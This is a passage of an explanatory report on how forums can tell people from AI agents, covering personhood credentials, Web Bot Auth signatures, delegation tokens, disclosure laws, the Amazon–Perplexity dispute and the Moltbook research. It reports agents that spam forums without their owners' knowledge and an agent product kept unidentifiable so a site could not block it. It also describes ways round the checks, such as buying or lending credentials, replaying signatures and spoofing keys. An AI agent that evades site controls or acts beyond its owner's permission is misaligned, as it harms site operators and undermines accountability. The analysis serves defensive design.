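Issuers can also combine these methods. The government of British Columbia issues a credential of this general kind, and not.bot starts from passports. Systems that grew out of online communities have stayed small. Adler and colleagues report that Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022 and Idena had several thousand.

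A forum can also act as its own issuer. If its members meet every year, they can vouch for one another in person, and no outside company needs to hold any data about them. The list of vouched-for members will be short, though, so they get less anonymity from the moderators.

### World ID and the regulators

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest of these systems. Its users visit an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs the face and irises, and receive a World ID on their phones. In April 2026, its product chief said that 18 million people had done so and had used their credentials 150 million times, or about eight times each. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* reports these figures and describes the company's difficulty in persuading people to be scanned.

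Eighteen million people, or about 0.2% of the world's population, have a World ID. If they were spread evenly, about 200 of the 95,000 people on the example forum would have one. The company opened its app to more than 150 countries in October, but its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

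Regulators have closed some of the places where people could get a World ID. On 3 October 2025, Colombia's regulator ordered World's operation there to shut down, and the order became final on 18 June 2026 when the regulator rejected the companies' appeal, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*. The regulator also ordered the companies to delete the iris templates they had stored. Nearly two million users had registered in Colombia, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*.

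Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, acted before World resumed scanning in the country. World's developer, Tools for Humanity, described its plans for Spain in an email on 23 January, and on 13 February the agency warned that they could violate European data protection law (AEPD, 2026). PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* stresses that the warning was a precaution, not a fine or a finding of a violation. The company nevertheless postponed its relaunch.

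Systems that need only a phone have had trouble too. In *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, Rijo (2026) reports that Yoti, a British identity company, withdrew the app from Spain on that date after a fine of €950,000 over biometric data. Existing users keep the app but get no updates, and an appeal could bring it back. If a forum accepts only one issuer, a withdrawal like this could stop newcomers from a whole country from joining.

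### What a passkey or a device token shows

Many sites already use passkeys, which replace passwords with a pair of cryptographic keys. The site sends a random number, and the user's device signs it with a private key made for that account. The device usually asks for a fingerprint, a face or a PIN first, but the site receives only the device's report that the check succeeded.

A passkey shows that whoever signed in controls the same key as last time, and perhaps that somebody touched a sensor. But one phone can hold passkeys for forty accounts on the same forum. Password managers can also store passkeys in software, so a program may be able to sign in without anybody touching anything.

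Privacy Pass is an internet standard for anonymous tokens. A trusted server checks, for example, that a visitor's device is a genuine phone or that somebody has just solved a puzzle on it. The server then signs tokens without seeing the form in which the device will later present them. A site can verify the signature but can't link the token to the occasion when the server issued it.

Tokens therefore protect privacy much as a personhood credential does, but the basic version has no site-specific pseudonym, so the forum cannot tell whether two tokens came from the same phone. Some versions limit how many tokens a device receives, which makes mass sign-ups more expensive, but an attacker can buy more phones. Adler and colleagues reject hardware authenticators as proof of personhood because the devices are not scarce enough to show that each holder is a different person.

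### Credentials that people sell, lend or hand to an agent

A market in World IDs appeared before the project formally launched. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described it in May 2023, and CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* mentions prices as low as $30. The buyers were in China, where World did not operate, and the sellers were in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. World replied that the main problem was the sale of verified IDs. The iris scan behind a verified ID is genuine, so a better scanner would not prevent its sale.

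An issuer can make a sold credential less useful by checking the holder's face again. Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that when somebody uses World ID on Zoom, an app compares the phone's camera view with the Orb's encrypted record. A buyer would then need the seller's help each time. A forum that asks for proof only at sign-up doesn't get this protection.

Lending a credential means giving up less than selling it, and is harder to prevent. A stranger with no interest in a gardening forum can verify one account there for somebody else, giving up only the right to join that forum and keeping the credential for every other site. Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms" that do this in bulk if sites don't limit how often people can use their credentials. A limit doesn't stop lending, but each lender can then supply only one account per forum, whereas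 a hired puzzle solver can open a hundred in an hour.

Some people will verify their own accounts honestly and then let an agent post. The volunteer organiser from the earlier example has one account and one credential, and the forum sees the same valid proof whether she or her Dot wrote the message. Adler and colleagues concede that a site will struggle to notice a handover after sign-up, and suggest looking for behaviour such as activity at all hours. They also regard credentials as a way for an agent to show that a real person stands behind it, which applies to agents that identify themselves. A credential won't enforce a complete ban on agents.

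### What a limit does to an attacker's costs

Researchers at Cambridge found that getting past a text-message check costs 8 to 12 cents per account on several large platforms, according to not.bot. An attacker who wants to keep 1,000 accounts running on a forum for a year needs 12,000 accounts in total if moderators ban each one after a month.

| How the attacker gets an account | Cost per account | First 1,000 accounts | Whole year |
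|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message check only | $0.10 | $100 | $1,200 |
| Borrowed credential | $2 | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Bought credential, used on one forum | $30 | $30,000 | $360,000 |
| Bought credential, shared across 20 forums | $1.50 | $1,500 | $18,000 |

(The $30 is the lowest price reported for a World ID in 2023, and the $2 is invented. The sums ignore any discount for bulk purchases.)

Buying a credential makes the attack 300 times as expensive if the attacker targets only one forum, but the factor falls to 15 if the attacker uses the same credential on 20 forums. The forums can't warn each other about a banned credential, because the pseudonyms that protect members from tracking also protect the attacker.

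The number of people willing to sell or lend their credentials may limit an attacker more than the price. With a credential check, the attacker needs 12,000 different people over the year. If the issuer has a million holders and 1% of them are willing, only 10,000 credentials are available, and the attacker runs out after ten months whatever the budget. Accepting more issuers weakens this limit. With three issuers, the same person could supply up to three accounts, and the attacker can pick whichever credential is cheapest. Adler and colleagues accept this because they consider a single issuer for everyone too dangerous.

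Small campaigns remain affordable even when every account needs a credential. The Zurich researchers ran 34 accounts on r/changemyview, and credentials at $30 each would have cost them $1,020. They could also have asked 34 colleagues to verify one account each.

### Forged faces, dishonest issuers and people without access

Forgery is easiest when the whole check takes place online. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could already produce a realistic selfie of somebody holding a matching driving licence. The Digital Citizens Alliance, an American consumer group, found purported methods for fooling the identity service ID.me advertised for as little as $4.15, and purported verified accounts for between $50 and $1,020, though some of these may not have worked. Special scanners are harder to fool, but Forrester notes in *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In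 Mass Adoption* that people have tricked iris scanners before, and it expects a planned personal version of the Orb to have similar weaknesses.

A dishonest issuer can add keys to its list for people who don't exist, without forging anything. A forum would struggle to notice, since a valid proof doesn't reveal which key it came from. If the list is public, outsiders can at least count the keys and judge whether the total is plausible. Audits can also help, but an honest issuer may become dishonest under new management.

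Some people can't get a credential, including refugees who have lost their documents and people who live far from an Orb. The 850 million people without official ID couldn't use a document-based credential, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. To include them, a forum can accept several kinds of credential or let moderators admit people manually. Attackers will also apply for manual admission, so the forum still needs to check those applicants.

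### The dispute over privacy and power

Supporters of personhood credentials argue that if a forum can't tell people from agents by their behaviour, it may demand passports instead, and a leak would then connect members' legal names with everything they have posted. With a credential, the forum never holds the name. Somebody in an authoritarian country can criticise the government under a pseudonym and still show readers that she isn't one of a thousand fake accounts. A member who writes in a second language can answer an accusation of being a bot without defending her prose.

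Credentials also suit cases where the number of people matters more than who does the clicking. In Guatemala, organisers reserved some tickets to the singer Ricardo Arjona's concerts for World ID holders to keep out touts and their bots, according to Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand*. Requiring a credential would presumably also have worked against the students who spoiled Slashdot's poll.

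Critics mostly object to the enrolment, which a zero-knowledge proof can't make anonymous afterwards. World has given people tokens for their scans, and *Paying for Iris Scans*, from the American privacy group EPIC, doubts that people who sell their data know what they are agreeing to, since few read privacy policies or could understand them. World says that it keeps no central database and encrypts the data so the company can't read it. That limits what a thief or an employee could learn, but the system must still check whether a new iris matches an old one, so the people scanned have to trust whoever controls that comparison. The Spanish warning concerned the processing of irises and faces, and the Colombian order concerned the collection of biometric data. On the evidence so far, the critics have a much stronger case against the enrolment than against the proofs.

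Anonymity may also suffer even if the cryptography works. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people may speak less freely for fear of being traced, and that readers may dismiss anyone who stays unverified. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. A site could also trick members into uploading identity papers by pretending their credentials need renewing.

The critics' last argument is about who gains power. Tools for Humanity distributes every Orb, although it says it wants to hand over this role eventually. Sam Altman co-founded it and also runs OpenAI, whose agents add to the demand for proof of personhood. Two of the 2024 paper's lead authors worked at OpenAI too, though the paper explicitly endorses no particular system. The project also raised $52 million in July by selling its cryptocurrency, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale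 proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026).

Some of World's early customers also have money at stake. World lists Bain Capital and Pantera Capital among the first firms to help shape its Zoom service. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, notes that Pantera led the July sale and that Bain's cryptocurrency arm has bought tokens twice. Their interest in the service is therefore weak evidence of independent demand. World also offers to put Orbs in clients' offices, where employees may find it hard to refuse a scan. Adler and colleagues would answer that people should be able to choose among several issuers. That is a good answer in principle, but members of a forum that accepts only World ID have no such choice.

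Forums gain power too, because a ban tied to a credential is hard to escape. A member banned by mistake can't start again under a new name, as people do now. If the example forum banned everyone flagged by a check with a 5% false positive rate, it would shut out 4,750 people for as long as it kept their pseudonyms and they kept their keys. A forum that adopts credentials needs stronger evidence before it bans anyone, and it needs a person to review appeals.

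## Agents that identify themselves

Even with a personhood credential, a forum can't tell whether a member or her AI agent wrote a message. If the agent identified itself, the forum could tell, and could set terms for agents, such as a label on their posts or a daily limit. Signed requests already make it much harder for an attacker to impersonate a well-known agent. But neither hostile agents nor people have a reason to sign, so a missing signature doesn't help a forum tell them apart.

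### What an identifier should carry

Moderators dealing with a troublesome agent need to know that it is an AI, which system it is, who runs it, who it acts for and where to complain. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID that could contain all this information. It combines an identifier (a unique string of characters) with attributes such as the system's documentation, its past incidents and the name of its deployer, the organisation that runs it for users.

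The identifier refers to one instance of a system, roughly a single user's chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

Chan and colleagues describe an agent that collects recommendations for its owner and starts spamming discussion forums without the owner's knowledge. If one forum blocks the agent, it can move on to another. If the agent carries an ID, the forums can all report the same identifier to the deployer, which can investigate, shut the agent down and tell the owner. This works only if the deployer responds to complaints.

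More detailed IDs are also worse for privacy. Chan and colleagues would attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as in critical infrastructure. For a gardening forum, the deployer's name and a complaints address would usually be enough, since the deployer can look up the owner. But the deployer's records then become a target for thieves and for governments that want to know who is behind an agent.

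An ID also has to be hard to misuse. Ordinary web encryption prevents an attacker from altering an ID on its way to the forum, and a digital signature prevents an attacker from inventing one in a company's name. Preventing an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent requires a link between the ID and each thing the agent sends.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Most agents that identify themselves today do so by network address or by user-agent string, the line in a request's headers that names the browser or bot. Anyone can copy that line, as the attackers did who visited an online marketplace under a popular agent's name. Web Bot Auth replaces it with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

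1. The agent's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key on its website.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short text. The text contains at least the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the operator's key list, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the signature along with the request, a list of what the signature covers and a fingerprint of the key.
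4. The site fetches the key list from that address, or uses a recent copy, and picks the key that matches the fingerprint.
5. The site checks the signature with that key, and checks that it has not expired and that it names this site.

The agent calculates σ = Sign(k, m), where k is the private key and m is the signed text. The site then runs the check Verify(K, m, σ), where K is the public key, and accepts the request if the check succeeds and the expiry time has not passed. Nobody can produce a valid σ without k, and changing any part of m makes the check fail.

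The forum has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it stored only the keys, an attacker could publish a key on his own website, visit the forum once so that it saves the key, and then sign a request that names a famous company's address. The forum would find the saved key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the company. The company could not prevent this, because the forum would never check the company's key list.

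Forums should also check what an agent's signature covers, because the minimum version covers the site but not the page or the text of a post. Anyone who captures a signed request can reuse its signature to post different text on that site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, and the signature in their example lasts about three hours. Encryption makes requests difficult to capture, but a server that relays the traffic could do it. An agent can prevent others from changing the text by also signing a digest, a short code calculated from the post's text. The protocol makes the digest optional because most bots only fetch pages, so a forum that wants to verify that a post's text came from the agent should ask for one.

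An operator cannot cancel a stolen key immediately. It can remove the key from its list, but sites will accept the key until they next refresh their copies of the list, which may take a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at a certain address signed the request. Meunier and Major caution that it doesn't reveal who operates the agent, and that the agent may still be harmful or lack permission for what it is doing. An operator whose address has a bad reputation can switch to a new one. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

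A credential doesn't prove that the visitor is an agent. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person, a simple script and an agent look the same if they hold the same credential.

The signature normally identifies a company's service rather than one owner's agent. If every Dot signed with OpenAI's key, the forum would learn that Tuesday's message came through OpenAI, and the account name would show on whose behalf. The forum could then label that message without labeling Wednesday's. But blocking OpenAI's address would also block every other member's Dot.

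Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, formed a working group. According to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog, the group was due to submit its specifications by 30 April 2026. In September, the group was still on the first version of its own draft. That version expires on 5 March 2027, and the details may change before then.

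Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the draft. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), which has a co-author from Amazon, describes a card on which an operator states its agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. Xu and colleagues report that Visa based its system for purchases by agents on Web Bot Auth, and that Google's reCAPTCHA treats the protocol's signatures as one sign that a visitor is an agent, then scores the agent's intent. A forum may not need to check signatures itself, since a service in front of its website can do so.

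### From the agent to its owner

A forum may recognise an agent without knowing whether its owner allowed it to post. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, therefore separate authentication, which confirms who somebody is, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. They propose three digital tokens:

- a user token, like the one a site receives when somebody signs in through an outside login service;
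- an agent token, which identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits;
- a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two.

The organiser would sign in to her login service, register her Dot there and sign a delegation that lets it post in the shifts thread until Sunday. The forum could verify all three tokens and reject any post the Dot makes elsewhere. The forum would still have to decide whether to allow agents in that thread, because the delegation gives only the organiser's permission.

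South and colleagues also suggest linking the user token to proof of personhood. A forum for people could then admit agents with a verified person behind them. If the forum can recognise the same person again, it can also limit how many agents each person has, which a signature from OpenAI or Meta would not allow.

Forums can't yet rely on such tokens. South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets a person give a calendar app access to an airline booking. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that access passes in a single step from one service to another. An agent may act hours after the person consents and hand part of the job to a second agent. Developers often give the agent a permanent key with very broad powers or let it reuse its owner's token, which makes it look like the owner to the site. The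 review found no widely used token that records the whole chain of delegation in a form others can verify.

*AICID* (2026) proposes a narrower scheme for science, an identifier for AI systems that write research papers. Whoever registers one must first sign in with an ORCID, the identifier that many researchers put on their publications. If the AI's paper contains invented data, the ORCID identifies the person responsible. That link is only as reliable as the ORCID record, which anybody can create with an email address. A forum could use the same method by requiring an established member to register each agent and answer for its posts.

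### What disclosure laws require

Some laws already require bots to identify themselves, but to people and not to web servers. None of the three below requires a signature.

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires | Main gap on a forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, SB 1001 | 1 July 2019 | Nobody may use an undisclosed bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote | Covers only accounts whose posts are all, or substantially all, automated |
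| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for human | Does not cover most agents that post in threads |
| Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know it, unless it is obvious | Binds the system's provider, not an owner who tells an agent to pose as a person |

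SB 1001 probably wouldn't cover the organiser's account, since she types most of her own messages. It probably wouldn't have covered the Zurich accounts on r/changemyview either, because researchers used them to try to change opinions, not to sell anything, and approved every comment before it appeared.

Article 50 is broader because it doesn't depend on an intent to deceive. If a Dot replies to a European member, OpenAI must have designed it so that the member knows it is an AI. It is less clear whether this duty extends to people who only read the thread. Under Article 50(4), anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. This second duty doesn't apply to somebody who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes.

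Even if every agent complied, moderators would still lack information. Chan and colleagues note that people who know they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one, or whom to pursue if it causes harm. Moderators who want to know more have to ask for it in their forum's rules.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant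 and block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law in the United States, and a similar California law. A district court issued an injunction against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the injunction within about a week and overturned it on 4 August.

Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of customers who use such a browser. On 10 September the court rejected another request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects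 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what an agent is. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement in which Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly and only with restaurants that agree. On that view, an agent is another business, and the shop may ask it to identify itself. The digital rights group EFF argued in court that the user operates the tool, so the toolmaker doesn't access the site. A customer doesn't have to tell a shop which browser extension she uses, and on that view Comet is just a more capable extension.

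The ruling answers this only for anti-hacking law. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. That could make customers responsible. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that Amazon's rules for agents address the agents' users, so customers, if anyone, are in breach. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, says that if such terms bind everyone, people could face serious legal trouble for visiting a site without studying its conditions, but if they don't, a site that has clearly refused agents has no legal support.

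Contract claims can still be effective. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, a data company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an appeals ruling against LinkedIn on hacking law, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and LinkedIn obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

Amazon has since changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. The evening before, it had begun blocking Meta's Muse, saying that the agent did not identify itself. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon could not use robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the bots it wants to keep out, because Muse gave no name to list. Muse runs on a virtual machine rather than in the user's browser, so the Comet ruling may not protect Meta. Ropes & Gray think a court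 could decide differently if a company's own servers contact the site.

Perplexity refused to have Comet identify itself, since doing so would have made Comet easy to block and brought no benefit in return. If a forum bans every agent that identifies itself, honest owners will also have a reason to hide theirs. Chan and colleagues suggest offering agents an advantage for identifying themselves, such as letting them skip a CAPTCHA if they show an ID. Higher posting limits could have the same effect.

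### Agents that will not sign

The usual objection to all these schemes is that spammers won't sign. Supporters reply that a site can admit declared agents on known terms and treat everything undeclared with more suspicion. To see how far this works, suppose again that 3,000 of the example forum's 5,000 agents are personal agents with responsible owners and 2,000 are hostile. The forum runs its usual check on every account that hasn't declared an agent. The check catches 90% of both kinds of agent and wrongly flags 5% of people.

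| | No agents sign | 80% of personal agents sign |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared accounts | 100,000 | 97,600 |
| Agents among them | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Hostile agents flagged | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Personal agents flagged | 2,700 | 540 |
| People flagged | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are hostile agents | 19% | 25% |
| Share of flagged accounts that are people | 51% | 67% |

Signing takes 2,160 harmless agents off the moderators' list, so a somewhat larger share of the rest is hostile. But an undeclared account is now less likely to be an agent, and a flagged account is more likely to be a person, because only agents have left the undeclared group. A forum that responded by punishing flagged accounts more harshly would mostly punish its human members. Meunier and Major reach a similar conclusion about single requests and warn that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender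 is automated, human or evading anything.

The supporters' reply works better once moderators have other evidence that an account is run by an agent. Signing raises the hostile share of the forum's undeclared agents from 40% to 77%, because most of the honest ones declare themselves. Moderators can then reasonably treat failure to declare as an offence, without having to show that the agent's posts were spam. Proving that an account is run by an agent is still as difficult as before.

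Hostile agents may also sign. An attacker who owns one domain can create any number of web addresses under it, each with its own keys, at no extra cost. If the forum allows each new address five posts a day, a thousand addresses can make 5,000. The forum therefore has to apply its limits to whole domains, or to the members who register agents.

### Anonymous people and small developers

Treating all undeclared accounts as suspect mostly affects people, who hold 95,000 of the 97,600 undeclared accounts. They can't avoid suspicion by signing their requests, because Web Bot Auth doesn't authenticate people or anonymous visitors. If the forum slows down or blocks undeclared accounts, its members will need a personhood credential or some other proof, and those who can't get one will be worse off than a declared spam bot. Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without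 an ID, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. The case for admitting members who have never used an agent is even stronger.

A small developer needs only a domain, a file of keys and software that signs requests. Getting sites to trust the signature is harder, because a new address has no history. A forum that admits only names it knows will admit OpenAI, Google and Meta but not an unknown developer. Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents could lose access to services or have to move to a large deployer. They suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. That would help hobbyists, but spammers could use it just as easily. A forum could use the resulting ID to recognise a returning agent, but the ID alone would give it no reason to trust a new one.

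Hobbyists also lose more privacy. The owner of a Dot would share a key with many other people, but a hobbyist who runs a single agent at home may be the only person using her key. Every site she visits could recognise the key, and sites that compared their records could track her between them. For this reason, Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to one person. A hobbyist could use a different key and address for each site, but would then have to build a reputation on each one separately. A forum can make this easier by letting her register the agent under her existing pseudonym, so it inherits her standing and moderators never need her legal name.

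## Proving that an account is run by an agent

A signed web request shows whose key an account uses, but a person can use that key as easily as an agent can. This is a problem for communities that want agents as members and people only as spectators. They can set a test that people are too slow to pass, or ask for cryptographic evidence of which software is running. A speed test keeps out a person working alone, but not one who gives the test to a model. Cryptographic evidence is harder to fake, but it doesn't identify the person giving the software instructions.

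### Who was posting on Moltbook

Proving that an account is run by an agent became a practical problem with Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents could post. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. Its agents typically ran on OpenClaw, a free program that runs on its owner's computer and works through a checklist at set intervals, called heartbeats. Within days the agents had apparently founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete, and screenshots of their posts were in the news.

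Moltbook had no way of checking that its members were agents. The cloud security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's whole database, take over any account and edit any post. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that a person could also publish as an "agent" with a simple web request. Moltbook fixed the database within hours. But Gal Nagli, who led Wiz's research, told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a post was written by an agent or by a person posing as one.

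The database listed 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner, but that average is misleading because anyone could register agents in bulk with a short program. Moltbook later claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). But in *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found only 120,811 accounts that had posted by 9 March. The 108,490 agent profiles they collected belonged to 106,916 different owners. Most registered agents apparently never posted, and most active ones were their owner's only agent.

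A few people could still dominate the site. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes two accounts, probably run by one operator, that published 7,179 spam posts on 31 January, including 4,999 in one minute.

### What the posting times show

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate agents acting alone from agents prompted by a person. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas people prompt their agents at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by the average interval. This coefficient of variation is 0 for an account that posts exactly every four hours and rises as the timing becomes less regular.

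Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

The test probably overstates human influence, because a heartbeat only prompts an agent to consider posting. If an agent posts at each heartbeat with probability p, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at one heartbeat in ten without any human involvement therefore scores about 0.95. It would score below 0.5 only if it posted at more than three quarters of its heartbeats.

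According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook also shortened the heartbeat in its instructions from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during the study. An agent that posted at every heartbeat for five days before the change and five days after would score 1.2 and count as human-influenced.

Li's main evidence for the method comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. (That baseline is hard to reconcile with the 54.8% above.) The result suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but an owner who logs an agent in quickly doesn't necessarily write its posts. Li found no association between regularity and two other signals, promotional wording and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account.

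Irregular timing isn't enough to show that a person is involved, because plainly automated accounts can be irregular too. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting at the end of their study, and 99 were irregular. One of them had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts, so the two results don't directly conflict.

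Very short gaps between comments are better evidence of automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) found a 601-character comment that an account called Dominus posted 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, so software must have sent it. But a script could have posted text that a person had written earlier.

The share of Moltbook's posts that people wrote or dictated therefore remains unknown. Some later studies, such as *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), list this uncertainty as a limitation and analyse the posts anyway. There is firmer evidence about individual posts. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

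Fortune (2026) reported in March that Meta was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders. According to The Decoder, Meta's Vishal Shah described the attraction as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry helps establish who is responsible for an account, but not whether the agent or its owner wrote a given post.

### Tests that people are too slow to pass

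Moltbook did add a test that required an agent to solve a maths puzzle before its post became publicly visible. 10a Labs dates the test to early February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues date it to 25 February. Posts from the week before 25 February already carried a "verified" mark, which favours the earlier date.

In the week after 25 February, the share of verified posts fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, and the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the puzzle failed to reduce spam. But the figures don't isolate the puzzle's effect, because Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time and daily posts rose from about 12,000 to 32,000. The number of verified posts grew from roughly 7,300 to 8,700 a day. Most of the increase in daily posts was in those still waiting for verification, which rose from 3,500 to 21,100. If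 those stayed hidden, readers saw less of the new spam than the overall rate suggests.

A maths puzzle is a poor way to exclude people. 10a Labs notes that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post through Moltbook's programming interface.

Other developers have set tasks that are tedious for people, such as calculating a hash (a short code derived from a piece of data), decoding base64 or listing prime numbers. Xu and colleagues object that a ten-line script can do any of these without a language model. Passing shows that the visitor is automated, but not that it is an agent. BOTCHA, a small demonstration site, makes the task harder for such a script by describing a series of data operations in words and mixing in decoys that the visitor must ignore. The visitor has 30 seconds to interpret the instructions, write a program and submit the answer.

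Xu and colleagues designed aCAPTCHA, which they published in March 2026, to exclude both people and scripts. They describe a visitor by three abilities, ⟨x, r, s⟩: taking actions, reasoning about ordinary language, and remembering earlier steps. Each has the value 1 if the visitor demonstrates it within a time limit τ, and 0 if not. An agent is anything that scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩. A script lacks at least one of the abilities. A person has all three but is too slow, and so counts as ⟨0, 0, 0⟩. The test needs a time limit that satisfies

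T_agent ≪ τ ≪ T_human

where the two T's are the times that an agent and a person need.

The paper then sets two conditions. The test is secure if any visitor that falls short of ⟨1, 1, 1⟩ passes with a probability of at most ε, and complete if a genuine agent passes with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The paper proves the test secure only by assuming that a visitor that falls short of ⟨1, 1, 1⟩ cannot solve the tasks with a probability above ε, which is almost the same statement. Trials are therefore needed to establish whether a particular version of the test is secure.

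In their version, the visitor reads a dense technical report, averaging about 500 words, and answers a question about it within 15 seconds. The test has three rounds. The second report refers back to the answer from the first without naming it, and the third refers to both earlier answers. A late or wrong answer ends the test.

No people took the test. The authors instead estimated how long a person would need, from published measurements of reading and typing speed. An average report has 682 tokens, people read about 5 tokens a second, and an answer of 10 tokens takes about 11 seconds to type. With 0.35 seconds for a decision, the total is

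682 / 5 + 0.35 + 10 / 0.9 ≈ 148 seconds

per round. A person who reads the question first and skims for the answer could be faster than that, but would have to be ten times as fast to pass. It is plausible that the test excludes almost everyone who works without a model.

The results for agents are less convincing. Xu and colleagues ran 20 sessions with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6. The median answer took 7.1 seconds, and in 18 sessions (90%) every answer arrived in time. But that percentage measures only speed, and some sessions ended early because of a wrong answer. Only 47 of a possible 60 rounds were recorded, so at most 13 sessions can have reached the third round, and the agent passed no more than 65% of the time. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, and the researchers' simulation suggests that the time limit could be several times longer without admitting many people.

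The trial also used only 180 questions, each with a fixed answer, which the paper counts as 540 possible sessions when combined. A script with a list of those answers could pass every session without understanding anything. An operator who adopts the test would have to keep writing new reports and, as the authors accept, retire any that become known.

### What a passed test proves

A person can pass aCAPTCHA by giving it to an agent. Xu and colleagues answer that a person who reads or types anything will run out of time, and that if the model does everything, an agent really has passed. That is correct, but the account still belongs to the person, who can take over from the agent as soon as the test ends. Xu and colleagues also concede that the test can't exclude a person whose tools supply all three abilities in time.

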